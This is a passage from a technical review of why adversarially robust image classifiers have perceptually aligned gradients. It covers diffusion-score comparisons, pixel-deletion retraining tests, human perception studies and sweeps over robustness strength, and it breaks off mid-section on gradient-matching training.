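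*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) proves that the problem does not go away as the classifier improves. Its construction multiplies the true probability of a class by

$$1+\delta\sin(n x_1)$$

wherever the class is uncertain, and adjusts the other classes so that the total is still 1. As $\delta$ shrinks, the predictions approach those of the Bayes classifier. The gradient of the log-probability, however, changes by up to about $\delta n$, and $n$ can grow as fast as $\delta$ shrinks. With $\delta=0.001$ and $n=1000$, no probability of the chosen class changes by more than 0.1 per cent, but the gradient changes by up to 1, more than the length of the Bayes gradient in the two-class example.

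Among the standard methods of robust training, a gradient-norm penalty would act on this ripple directly. Adversarial training would hardly affect it if the attack radius were much larger than the ripple's wavelength of 0.006, because crossing the ripple changes the log-probability by at most 0.002. Real networks may or may not have ripples like this one.

Other measurements from guidance are less direct. *GradCheck* (2024) tracks the cosine between a classifier's gradients at successive denoising steps, which measures only how steady the gradients are. According to the paper, even a cosine close to 1 allows large differences in a few coordinates when the dimension is high. For a CIFAR-10 image, a cosine of 0.99 means that 2 per cent of one gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the other gradient, as much as 61 of its 3,072 values hold on average.

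*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) compares the endpoints of two searches instead of single vectors. Each search starts from a CIFAR-10 image and aims to reach a similar image of another class. One uses a class-conditional diffusion model, and the other follows the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier. One of the paper's two diffusion methods found images at least as close to the original as those from the classifier. The paper concludes that robust gradients point towards regions of the data further away than the nearest examples of the other class. This suggests that following a robust gradient differs from following the class score, though a search that keeps raising the classifier's confidence may simply overshoot the nearest examples. The paper tested one architecture, one diffusion model and one kind of attack.

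### Gradients taken through a denoiser

Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024), in *DiffAug*, also connect scores and classifier gradients. They add noise to an image, denoise it in one step, and give the result $\hat x$ to a classifier. The gradient with respect to the noisy image $x$ looked perceptually aligned. By the chain rule, this gradient is the classifier's gradient at $\hat x$ multiplied by the derivative of the denoiser, and they found that the alignment came from this multiplication.

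Their theorem describes that derivative. For an ideal denoiser,

$$\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x],$$

where the covariance is taken over the clean images that could lie behind $x$ (up to a rescaling in some diffusion models). Multiplying a gradient by this matrix stretches it along the directions in which those candidate images differ and shrinks it in the others.

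The noisy two-pixel camera shows how strong the effect can be. The classifier $f$ has gradient $(3,-1)$, with a tangent fraction of 0.45. At a noise level of 0.05, the denoiser multiplies the part along the diagonal by 0.97 and the part across it by 0.04. The gradient becomes about $(1.05,\,0.90)$, with a tangent fraction of 0.997, although the classifier is unchanged. Structure in such a gradient is therefore evidence about the denoiser. It is still relevant to robustness, because this is the true gradient of the denoiser and classifier combined, and together they form a more robust classifier.

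The theorem also concerns the manifold more than the score. Since $\hat x=x+\sigma^2\nabla\log p_\sigma(x)$, the denoiser's derivative depends on how the score changes with $x$, not on its direction. So a gradient passed through the denoiser can be almost tangent to the manifold and still be orthogonal to the score.

Sastry and colleagues used the idea to improve guidance by training classifiers on the noisy and denoised images together. Accuracy on images at random noise levels rose from 54.8 to 57.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8 to 36.1 per cent on ImageNet. The generated images improved slightly on a standard measure of quality. The gradients also looked more structured, but the team judged them by eye, so the results do not show whether they are closer to the score, the Bayes gradient or neither.

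### Robust classifiers as energy-based models

An energy-based model describes a density by assigning every image an energy, which is lower where the density is higher. For the density implied by a classifier's logits, the energy is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)},$$

and $-\nabla E(x)$ is then the classifier's own version of the overall score. Before comparing that vector with a diffusion score, one can check whether the energies themselves are plausible.

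The class logits of ordinary networks are not log-densities. Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to CIFAR-100 images and recorded how the class logit changed. If logits were log-densities, noise should lower them, since noisy photographs are rare. In an ordinary ResNet-18, however, the noisy images had a higher implied density than the real ones. Training with a gradient-norm penalty reduced this problem, which fits the view that robust training brings the implied density closer to the true one. But the penalty may just make the logits flatter, so that noise changes them less in either direction.

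*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compares the energies that classifiers assign to clean and adversarial images. It notes that adversarial examples tend to lie near or beyond the edge of the data, where density is low and energy should be high, but robust classifiers give clean and adversarial images nearly indistinguishable energies. The paper treats this similarity as desirable and trains classifiers to model clean images, adversarial images and labels jointly.

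The overlap is ambiguous evidence about the score. If the attacked images lie off the manifold, their true density is much lower, and a classifier that assigns them the same energy as clean images has the wrong density there. If attacks on robust classifiers stay closer to the manifold, as Kim and colleagues found, similar energies may be correct. Measuring the density of the same attacked images with a diffusion model would help determine which is the case. Even perfect agreement on the energies of these images would not establish the direction of the gradient, because two functions can have equal values at a set of points and quite different slopes there.

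## Retraining tests and human judgement

Retraining tests measure how much label information a gradient's highlighted pixels contain, and they do not require an estimate of the manifold or the density. Experiments with people test perceptual alignment, which is defined by what a person recognises. Neither a cosine nor a tangent fraction measures this.

### Deleting pixels and training again

In a retraining test, the experimenter first ranks the pixels of each image by the absolute value of the gradient. In remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced, the experimenter then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant in both the training and test images, and trains a new network on the modified training images. If the new network's accuracy is much lower, the replaced pixels held much of the information about the label. In keep-and-retrain, the experimenter replaces the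 lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should fall only slightly if the ranking is good.

Retraining is necessary because the original network was trained only on complete images and might fail on images with missing pixels, whichever pixels are missing. When Shah and colleagues skipped this step, they got inconsistent results across architectures.

They also proposed a combined score, DiffROAR. For a fraction $k$ of the pixels,

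$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy from the top }k\;-\;\text{accuracy from the bottom }k,$$

with a newly trained network for each term. A random ranking scores zero on average.

Suppose an image has four black-or-white pixels and one of two equally common labels. Pixel 1 always matches the label, pixel 2 matches it in 80 per cent of images, and pixels 3 and 4 are random. Keeping half the pixels gives these accuracies, in per cent:

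| Ranking, largest gradient first | Top half kept | Bottom half kept | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

Keeping the top half is keep-and-retrain, and keeping the bottom half is the same as removing the top half and retraining.

The ranking depends only on the size of the gradient's entries. Flipping their signs at random would leave all these results unchanged but would destroy the gradient's cosine similarity with the score of the data. Retraining tests therefore show whether a gradient is large in the right places, but not whether it points in the right direction.

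### Results for standard and robust networks

Shah and colleagues computed DiffROAR on four datasets, keeping 5 to 100 per cent of the pixels and averaging over five runs. One of the datasets, ImageNet-10, groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Above zero | Further above zero |
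| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Above zero |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Below zero with under 40% of pixels kept | Above zero |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Below zero with under 40% of pixels kept | Above zero |

On SVHN, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard one. Networks trained with larger radii scored higher on all four datasets. Robust networks also outscored standard ones in three other architectures. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, the standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while versions trained against attacks of 6/255 per pixel scored about 15.

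Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in the two ResNets when they used loss gradients instead of logit gradients, so a function shared by all the logits can't explain the result.

The negative scores are harder to explain than the gap. The leakage that Shah and colleagues found on BlockMNIST would spread a standard network's gradient over places where the object appears in other images. That could bring the score close to zero, but it doesn't obviously explain why the smallest gradient entries would be more informative than the largest.

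Kim and colleagues ran remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain separately on CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network and many training radii (from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08 for Euclidean attacks). They deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained three new networks for each setting. Their score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for a random ranking.

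Scores rose strongly with the training radius, and higher scores went with lower accuracy on clean images. The one exception to both trends was the keep-and-retrain score for the plain loss gradient of networks trained against Euclidean attacks.

### How deleting pixels can mislead

The exception may be due more to the shape of the holes than to how informative the removed pixels are. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. If a gradient's largest entries form a solid patch, removing the patch loses information the network can't fill in, but keeping only the patch loses the rest of the picture. Such a gradient would do well in remove-and-retrain and badly in keep-and-retrain even if the patch were no more informative than any other.

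Kim and colleagues describe the gradients of their Euclidean-trained networks as smooth, and those of networks trained with a limit on each pixel as sparse and discontinuous. For the same loss of accuracy, the smooth gradients did better in remove-and-retrain and the sparse ones did better in keep-and-retrain, as this explanation predicts. DiffROAR is probably less affected, because the smallest entries of a smooth gradient also form patches. One could check this by ranking each image's pixels with the gradient from a different image, which would keep the typical patchiness but break the link with the image's content.

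The new network can also learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. The gradient depends on the predicted class, so the deleted pixels may form different shapes for different classes. This could favour robust networks, whose largest gradient entries often trace the object. The new network might recognise a horse from its outline alone, even if the remaining pixel values were useless. Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of black pixels and got the same results, but noise marks the deleted pixels just as clearly.

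The replacement value affects comparisons between attribution methods. In Kim and colleagues' tests, multiplying the gradient by the image raised the scores. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so mid-grey was zero and the multiplication moved grey pixels to the bottom of the ranking. If the replacement value was also mid-grey, deleting those pixels changed almost nothing, and part of the improvement came from how the test replaced pixels.

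A more basic limitation is that the retrained network may not use the same pixels as the original. If pixel 2 in the example were an exact copy of pixel 1, removing pixel 1 would not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original had used only pixel 1. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the retrained network learns the same features as the original.

A pixel ranking can do well in remove-and-retrain without using the original classifier. Bordt and colleagues ranked each pixel in MNIST32, their set of generated digits with known tangent spaces, by the tangent fraction of a vector that changes only that pixel. This ranking did better in remove-and-retrain than the gradient or any other explanation method they tested. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures which parts of the images contain information about the label, and these may differ from the parts a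 particular network uses.

### Asking people about gradient maps

Bordt and colleagues also asked 30 students to compare pairs of images, without telling them anything about explanations or manifolds. There were three tasks:

- On CIFAR-10, the students saw the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the image, and chose the map that better highlighted the object.
- In the first digit task, they saw the normal and tangent parts of the same attribution map and chose the more structured one.
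- In the second digit task, they chose the more structured of two randomly selected maps for the same digit.

In every task they could also answer that the two were similar.

| Task | Answers | Chose lower tangent fraction | Chose higher tangent fraction | Similar | Mean tangent fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| Digits, normal or tangent part | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 | 0 and 1 |
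| Digits, two maps | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 | 0.32 and 0.38 |

The students clearly preferred the more tangent images, which supports the idea that tangent vectors look better to people. However, the study compared attribution maps and parts of maps, not robust networks with standard ones, so it did not test whether robust training makes gradients look better by making them more tangent.

The preference has other possible causes. In the CIFAR-10 task, one map was multiplied by the photograph, which can add the object's outline regardless of what the network computes. The 300 answers also covered only 15 images, so a few easy cases could account for much of the margin.

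The 580 to 0 result is the least surprising, because even a random tangent vector looks structured. The instructions for both digit tasks showed scattered dots as an unstructured image and a letter "A" as a structured one, which may have led students to look for strokes. The second digit task is the most convincing, because students chose the more tangent map about twice as often as the other, even though the tangent fractions differed by only 0.06 on average.

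### Asking people about perturbed images

Showing people the perturbed image instead of the gradient avoids having to choose colours and scales to display the gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this in a pilot study with 11 people. They changed images of digits until a network assigned them to a chosen target class, then asked people for the most and second most plausible labels. They compared an ordinary network, one trained with a gradient penalty and one trained by distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softened probabilities.

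| Share of answers (%) | Ordinary network | Gradient penalty | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, target most plausible | 2.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, mistake reasonable | 26.0 | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| SVHN, target most plausible | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| SVHN, mistake reasonable | 63.3 | 81.5 | 25.4 |

A network's mistake counted as reasonable if the person gave the target label as either of their answers or found the digit unrecognisable. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so this is weak evidence. The MNIST attack also kept changing pixels until the network gave the target label or the attack reached a generous limit. It may therefore have made larger changes to images for networks that were harder to fool, and people notice larger changes more easily whatever their direction. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not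 include adversarially trained networks in this part of their work.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, controlled for the size of the change by giving every network the same limit on its Euclidean length. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three versions trained with radii of 1, 3 and 10. In most comparisons the limit was 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of length 30 alters each pixel value by about 8 per cent of its range, and random changes of that length do not affect what people see. Participants recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

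Changes from the standard network had almost no effect. At length 30, changes from the network trained with radius 3 made people abandon the original category about 90 per cent of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. To compare the networks, Gaziv and colleagues calculated how long a change had to be before people chose the target more than 10 per cent of the time:

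| Source of the change | Length needed |
|---|---|
| Network trained with radius 3 | 9 |
| Network trained with radius 10 | 11 |
| Blending in a photograph of the target class | 47 |
| Network trained with radius 1 | 196 |
| Standard network | Not reached |

The values 47 and 196 lie outside the range of 0 to 30 used for this calculation, so they are presumably extrapolations. The effect on people was strongest at a middle radius, but the retraining scores kept rising as the radius increased.

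This is the best evidence that robust networks' gradients point in directions that matter to people, because the length of the change can't explain the difference from the standard network. But the attacks take hundreds of gradient steps and end far outside the radius used in training, so the single gradient at the original photograph could be less meaningful.

The forced choice also means that the success rate overstates how convincing the images are. When the attack started from random noise, people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, more often than when it started from photographs, even though the images for some categories were often unconvincing. People had to press one of nine buttons, with no option for "none of these", so a faint resemblance to the target may have been enough for them to choose it.

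Later studies used robust networks to help people recognise images. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered images to raise the network's logit for the correct class instead of lowering it, and people named animals more accurately as the permitted change grew. Ordinary image enhancement did not help, although it altered the pixels more. The researchers then taught people to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, starting with easy, strongly enhanced images. On unaltered test images, these learners' margin of accuracy above chance was 33 to 72 per cent larger than a control group's. This gain combines the effects of enhancing images and choosing easier ones.

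To find changes that a network ignores, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered photographs in ways that strongly changed their representation at one stage of the network but preserved the response at a later one, then asked people to classify the results. On the same images, accuracy closely tracked people's for robust networks but for only some standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extended the comparison to brain scans, using changes too small for people to notice, and also found a closer match for robust networks than for standard ones.

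### Where robust networks and people disagree

Agreement near a photograph does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-free search to find images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They searched the codes of BigGAN, so every image was one the generator could produce. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers for 1,008 such images.

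Each of the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85 per cent of the time. The low figures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they appear, because two classifiers give opposite answers to every image. Each human answer therefore matches exactly one of the two, and the four figures must average 50 per cent. Reznik and colleagues confirmed by simulation that a classifier that judged like a person could still have reached about 86 per cent, at the expense of the others. The result therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the rest.

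A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in the search. On average, a classifier agreed with a participant 67.3 per cent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Agreement with people was not significantly related to accuracy under attack, which ranged from 42 to 64 per cent. All these classifiers were trained or tested against the same small change per pixel, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the training radius. It also included no standard networks, so robust training may still have brought the classifiers closer to people.

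Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only in small neighbourhoods of its training images, whereas the images in their own study could lie outside them. Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness using On-Manifold ImageNet, where networks trained against pixel attacks were still easy to fool by moving along the generator's manifold. A classifier can therefore have gradients that people find meaningful at a photograph, yet place the boundary between two classes where people would not.

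## Sweeps over robustness strength

A sweep can show whether alignment keeps rising as robustness strength increases, while comparing one standard network with one robust network shows only whether alignment is higher in the robust one. To run a sweep, the experimenter trains many networks with the same architecture and data, changes only the robustness strength, and plots accuracy, sensitivity and alignment against that strength.

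The shape of these curves matters because nearly everything about a network changes with robustness strength. For example, its gradients become shorter and smoother, and its predictions become less confident. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated across the sweep, even if neither causes the other. A curve that rises and then falls is less likely to arise by coincidence, so it gives better evidence about the cause.

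### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues ran the most complete sweep. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 10 random seeds, using a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training with Euclidean attacks. They also used a smoothness penalty, which adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

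to the loss and becomes stronger as $\lambda$ increases. For each network, they measured how far equally long perturbations on and off the estimated manifold moved the output vector.

With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the strength of robust training increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily and dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant. On-manifold sensitivity fell only at high strengths, where accuracy also dropped steeply. The results were consistent across training methods.

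This order fits the argument that a robustness penalty first removes sensitivity the network doesn't need for classification. The simultaneous fall in on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy is less informative, because a classifier whose output hardly changes between real images can't tell the classes apart.

The crossing point is also less important than it looks, because for small perturbations the tangent fraction there is only at its chance level of 0.20. When off-manifold sensitivity is half of on-manifold sensitivity, the tangent fraction is 0.38. Off-manifold sensitivity has to fall to about one fifth of on-manifold sensitivity before half of the gradient's squared length is tangent.

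The left end of the curves seems to conflict with the result of Bordt and colleagues. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had an average tangent fraction slightly above chance, so it should have been more sensitive on the manifold than off it. The difference in training data could explain the conflict, because Bordt and colleagues trained on autoencoder reconstructions, which lack some fine texture, while Srinivas and colleagues trained on the original photographs. Alternatively, the perturbations in the sweep may have been too large for the gradient to predict their effect.

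### The peak in similarity to the score

On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS similarity between the networks' gradients and the diffusion score rose gradually up to an intermediate robustness strength, then declined. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s showed the same pattern on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where similarity and accuracy both declined at the largest radii.

The experiments on full-size ImageNet photographs used published robust networks, and the similarity only rose as robustness strength increased. This does not contradict the peak, since people who publish robust networks have little reason to include ones that classify badly.

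Srinivas and colleagues divide the sweep into three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still high | Roughly constant | High | Rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | High | Around its peak |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

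They suggest that robust training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes classifier has, and they criticise standard robustness benchmarks for not distinguishing perturbations on the manifold from those off it.

Off-manifold robustness explains the rise in similarity better than the decline. The tangent fraction depends on the ratio of the classifier's on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivities. If both fall in proportion at high strengths, the gradient becomes shorter but no less tangent. The similarity could then decline only because the gradient turned within the tangent space or because of a measurement artifact. Plotting the ratio through the excessive regime would show whether the gradients leave the manifold again.

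### How little robustness is enough

Gradients can look aligned well before a network is robust in the usual sense. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training radius | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
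|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Even at a radius of 1/255, the gradients visibly followed the object. Large attacks of 32/255 on these networks often turned an image into something like another class, such as a frog into a deer, while the same attack on the standard network added only noise. This comparison was by eye, but Lunk and colleagues measured a matching change. In their five-seed sweep on CIFAR-10, training with a small radius hardly affected accuracy but clearly reduced the gradient's L1 norm and made the gradient sparser. Published ResNet-50s for ImageNet showed the same pattern.

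The accuracies in the table also cast some doubt on the name "Bayes-aligned". No classifier is more accurate than the Bayes classifier, so a network that approached it in every respect would gain accuracy. Accuracy without an attack is flat up to a radius of 2/255 and then falls, so if larger radii bring the gradients closer to those of the Bayes classifier, they also make the predictions worse.

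Small and middle radii also did best when Aggarwal and colleagues used the networks for other tasks. A standard network trained on photographs of house numbers classified 54.0 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 76.0 per cent at a radius of 1/255 and 77.3 per cent at 4/255, but only to 69.3 per cent at 8/255. In locating birds in photographs, the success rate rose from 60.4 per cent with standard training to 77.9 per cent at the smallest radius, then fell to 69.9 per cent at the largest. The locations came from class activation maps, which use a late layer of the network, so the bird result is at most indirect evidence about input gradients.

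Generating images from noise seems to require much more robustness than getting clear gradients at a photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* started from random noise and followed each network's gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For a network with 43 per cent accuracy under attacks of 8/255, the results looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable images, and only for some classes, such as horses, dogs and deer. A radius that gives clear gradients at a photograph may therefore be far too small for image generation, which is another reason to treat the two phenomena separately.

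### Input alignment against robustness

Etmann and colleagues plotted input alignment against measured robustness instead of the penalty weight. Measured robustness is a better horizontal axis for comparing training methods, because a noise level and a penalty weight have no common unit. They trained 16 networks on MNIST with gradient-penalty weights from 10 to 180,000, stopping before the networks began to degenerate. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven weights from $10^4$ to $10^7$. For 1,000 validation images per network, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary with three attacks and with a linear approximation.

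On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance under all the estimates. On MNIST it also rose, but levelled off at a distance of about 2.4 because of the bias terms. The difference between the top two logits is $x\cdot v+\beta$, where $v$ is its gradient and $\beta$ its bias term. On MNIST, the typical size of $x\cdot v$ was close to that of the whole difference up to that distance, then quickly fell to less than half of it. From there on, the networks became more robust by relying on the bias term, which doesn't require the gradient to resemble the image. On ImageNet, the typical size of $x\cdot v$ rose from about 40 per cent of that of the whole difference to almost 100 per cent, so those networks became more like the linear classifier for which alignment and distance are equal.

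The relation is much weaker across individual images. Within an MNIST network, images further from the boundary had higher alignment, but on ImageNet no network showed a visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues point out that the inner product of image and gradient had a median near zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Taking the absolute value hides this, and the rise in median alignment then means only that the inner products became more spread out.

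Smoother gradients could produce that spread even if they were unrelated to the particular image. Photographs are smooth, and the inner product of two smooth images tends to be larger in magnitude by chance than that of a smooth image and noise. Pairing each gradient with a different photograph would be an easy check. If the median still rose with robustness, the ImageNet result would be weak evidence that image structure reappears in the gradient. The MNIST result is better evidence because it also holds from image to image.

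### Measures that keep rising

Some measures show no peak. DiffROAR, the retraining score of Shah and colleagues, kept growing with the training radius. Gradient sparsity also kept growing in the sweep by Lunk and colleagues when attacks limited the change to each pixel. They measured sparsity by counting the gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This count rises automatically when gradients shrink, but Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's length, showed the same trend.

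These results are compatible with a peak in similarity to the score. Retraining tests don't measure the gradient's direction, which can become less similar to the score while the largest entries stay on the object. Sparsity has even less to do with the score, since a gradient with a single non-zero entry is as sparse as possible whether or not it resembles the score. The sweeps may also have stopped too early, since the retraining experiments, unlike those of Srinivas and colleagues, did not deliberately continue until accuracy collapsed.

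The study that generated images from noise also reports a steady trend. Its authors took 18 published CIFAR-10 networks and estimated the dimension of the region that each network confidently assigns to a class. From the variances $\lambda_j$ of the generated images along their principal directions, they calculated the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

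which equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly over them. It fell from about 3,060, almost the full 3,072 dimensions, for a standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. For photographs of a single class it was about 10.

Part of this trend is built into the method. A standard network needs only a tiny change before it confidently assigns noise to a class, so its generated images are almost the same as the noise they started from, which has nearly full dimension. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. The estimated dimension is therefore closely tied to how far the noise has to move, and a link between that distance and robust accuracy is unsurprising.

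Plotting results against robust accuracy also differs from plotting them against training radius. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a final radius of 32/255. Its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was 28 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a network trained at 8/255. The network trained with the larger radius would therefore appear on the left of a robust-accuracy plot, among the less robust ones, so excessive robustness in the sense of Srinivas and colleagues can't show up as a decline at the right-hand end.

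### Why the similarity might fall

The explanation closest to that of Srinivas and colleagues is a loss of class information. If the training radius is large enough, the attack can turn an image into a member of another class. Tsipras and colleagues note that training against such attacks would be impossible. To change CIFAR-10 images visibly, they used attacks of Euclidean length 4.7, 15 times their training radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) describe an intermediate range in which some perturbations change what a person sees and others do not. They argue that standard training methods do not extend well to this range. In the extreme case, two images of different classes lie within the training radius of each other, and the best robust classifier for the pair gives both the same label.

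A classifier can lose class information without its gradient changing direction. Shaeiri and colleagues consider two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction. Under Euclidean attacks, the boundary halfway between the classes remains optimal at every attack radius up to half the distance between the means. At that radius, accuracy under attack falls to chance. The gradient keeps the direction of the Bayes gradient throughout this range.

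By contrast, when attacks limit the change to each feature separately, alignment could begin to decline before accuracy visibly falls. Suppose one feature has a mean of $+3$ in one class and $-3$ in the other, and 100 weaker features have means of $\pm0.5$, all with variance 1. The Bayes classifier weights each feature in proportion to its mean. The best robust linear classifier first shrinks each mean toward zero by the attack radius, stopping at zero, so at a radius of 0.5 it uses only the strong feature. The cosine between its gradient and the Bayes gradient falls from 1 to 0.51, but its accuracy without an attack is still 99.9 per cent.

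Another possibility is that strong robust training makes gradients too smooth. *SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, found that robust classifiers have smooth gradients that change little when one adds noise to the image. Randomized smoothing shows what happens if this goes too far. For an ideal classifier of noisy images, the gradient of the log-odds between classes $i$ and $j$ is

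$$\frac{\mathbb E[x_0\mid x,i]-\mathbb E[x_0\mid x,j]}{\sigma^2},$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image behind $x$. As $\sigma$ increases, $x$ reveals less about $x_0$, and the two expectations approach the average images of the classes. The gradient then becomes the same faint picture at every photograph, perhaps the average dog minus the average frog. Such a network would still be the Bayes classifier for its noisy images.

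The fixed noise level of the reference score could create a peak in alignment even if no network's gradients got worse. For example, suppose the data is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 along a coarse pattern and 0.2 along a fine one. At a point one standard deviation out in both, the score at noise level 0.5 has a cosine of 0.89 with the score at level 0.1 and 0.71 with the score at level 2. If the reference level were 0.5, networks that each matched the score perfectly at their own noise level would therefore appear to peak near 0.5. Srinivas and colleagues found a decline on two datasets with different reference levels, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because they used only one level per dataset.

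LPIPS might also react to contrast. Strong robust training shrinks gradients, so if all networks shared one brightness scale, gradients from the most robust networks would appear almost uniformly grey. Rescaling each gradient separately would avoid this. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* shows that changes too small to see can reverse an LPIPS judgement, though only when an attacker chooses them to do so. Accidental reversals are unlikely to produce the same curve over 10 seeds. Srinivas and colleagues also show gradients from excessively robust networks that look unaligned to the eye.

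Training may fail at large radii. Shaeiri and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training could not reduce the training loss on MNIST at radii above about 0.35, and had similar trouble on CIFAR-10. Starting from a network already trained at a smaller radius solved the problem within five epochs. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 and then at 0.4 had 90 per cent accuracy under attacks of radius 0.4, compared with 15 per cent for one trained only at 0.3. Its gradients were also more concentrated on the digit, so gradients still seemed to improve at a radius where training from scratch fails.

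At a perturbation radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. One network still seemed to reach 80 per cent accuracy under the attack used in training, but stronger attacks reduced this to between 14 and 20 per cent. The network had learned to make its gradients useless to the training attack, and such gradients would also match the score poorly.

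The sweep by Srinivas and colleagues has a related weakness. For large gradient-norm and smoothness penalties, they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the increase in the penalty weight but kept the number of epochs the same. With a weight ten times as large, each step did only a tenth as much to reduce the classification loss, so the networks with the largest penalties may have been undertrained. Undertraining can't explain the decline under adversarial training or randomized smoothing, for which they report no reduction in the learning rate.

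A few results that use neither LPIPS nor a diffusion model also favour middle radii. Gaziv and colleagues found the strongest effect on people at a middle radius. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, saliency maps overlapped most with human gaze at a radius of 1 and least at a radius of 5. The skin-lesion gradients in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* also looked clearest at middle radii. The differences are small, but together the results make it unlikely that the decline is only an artefact of the measure. The exact position of the peak, however, may well depend on the reference noise.

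Each explanation predicts the result of a different control:

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of class information | Repeat the sweep with classes that are further apart | The peak moves to larger radii |
| Over-smoothed gradients | Compare gradients at different images of the same class | They become nearly identical beyond the peak |
| Fixed noise level in the score | Use scores at several noise levels | The peak moves to stronger training as the noise increases |
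| LPIPS reacting to contrast | Give all gradients the same contrast | The decline disappears |
| Failed optimisation | Start from a less robust network and train for longer | The decline begins later or disappears |

Only the controls for class information and optimisation require new networks. The other three could use the networks and diffusion models from the existing sweep.

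## Training that imposes alignment directly

A sweep over robustness strength can't show whether aligned gradients cause robustness or result from it. To test this, an experimenter can train a network to have aligned gradients, without attacks or noise, and then measure its robustness. If the network is still easy to fool, alignment is probably a by-product of robust training. If it is robust, alignment may be the cause, unless the training also changed something else.

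### Matching gradients to a reference

Ganz and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. It depends on the angle between each logit gradient and a reference direction $g(x,i)$:

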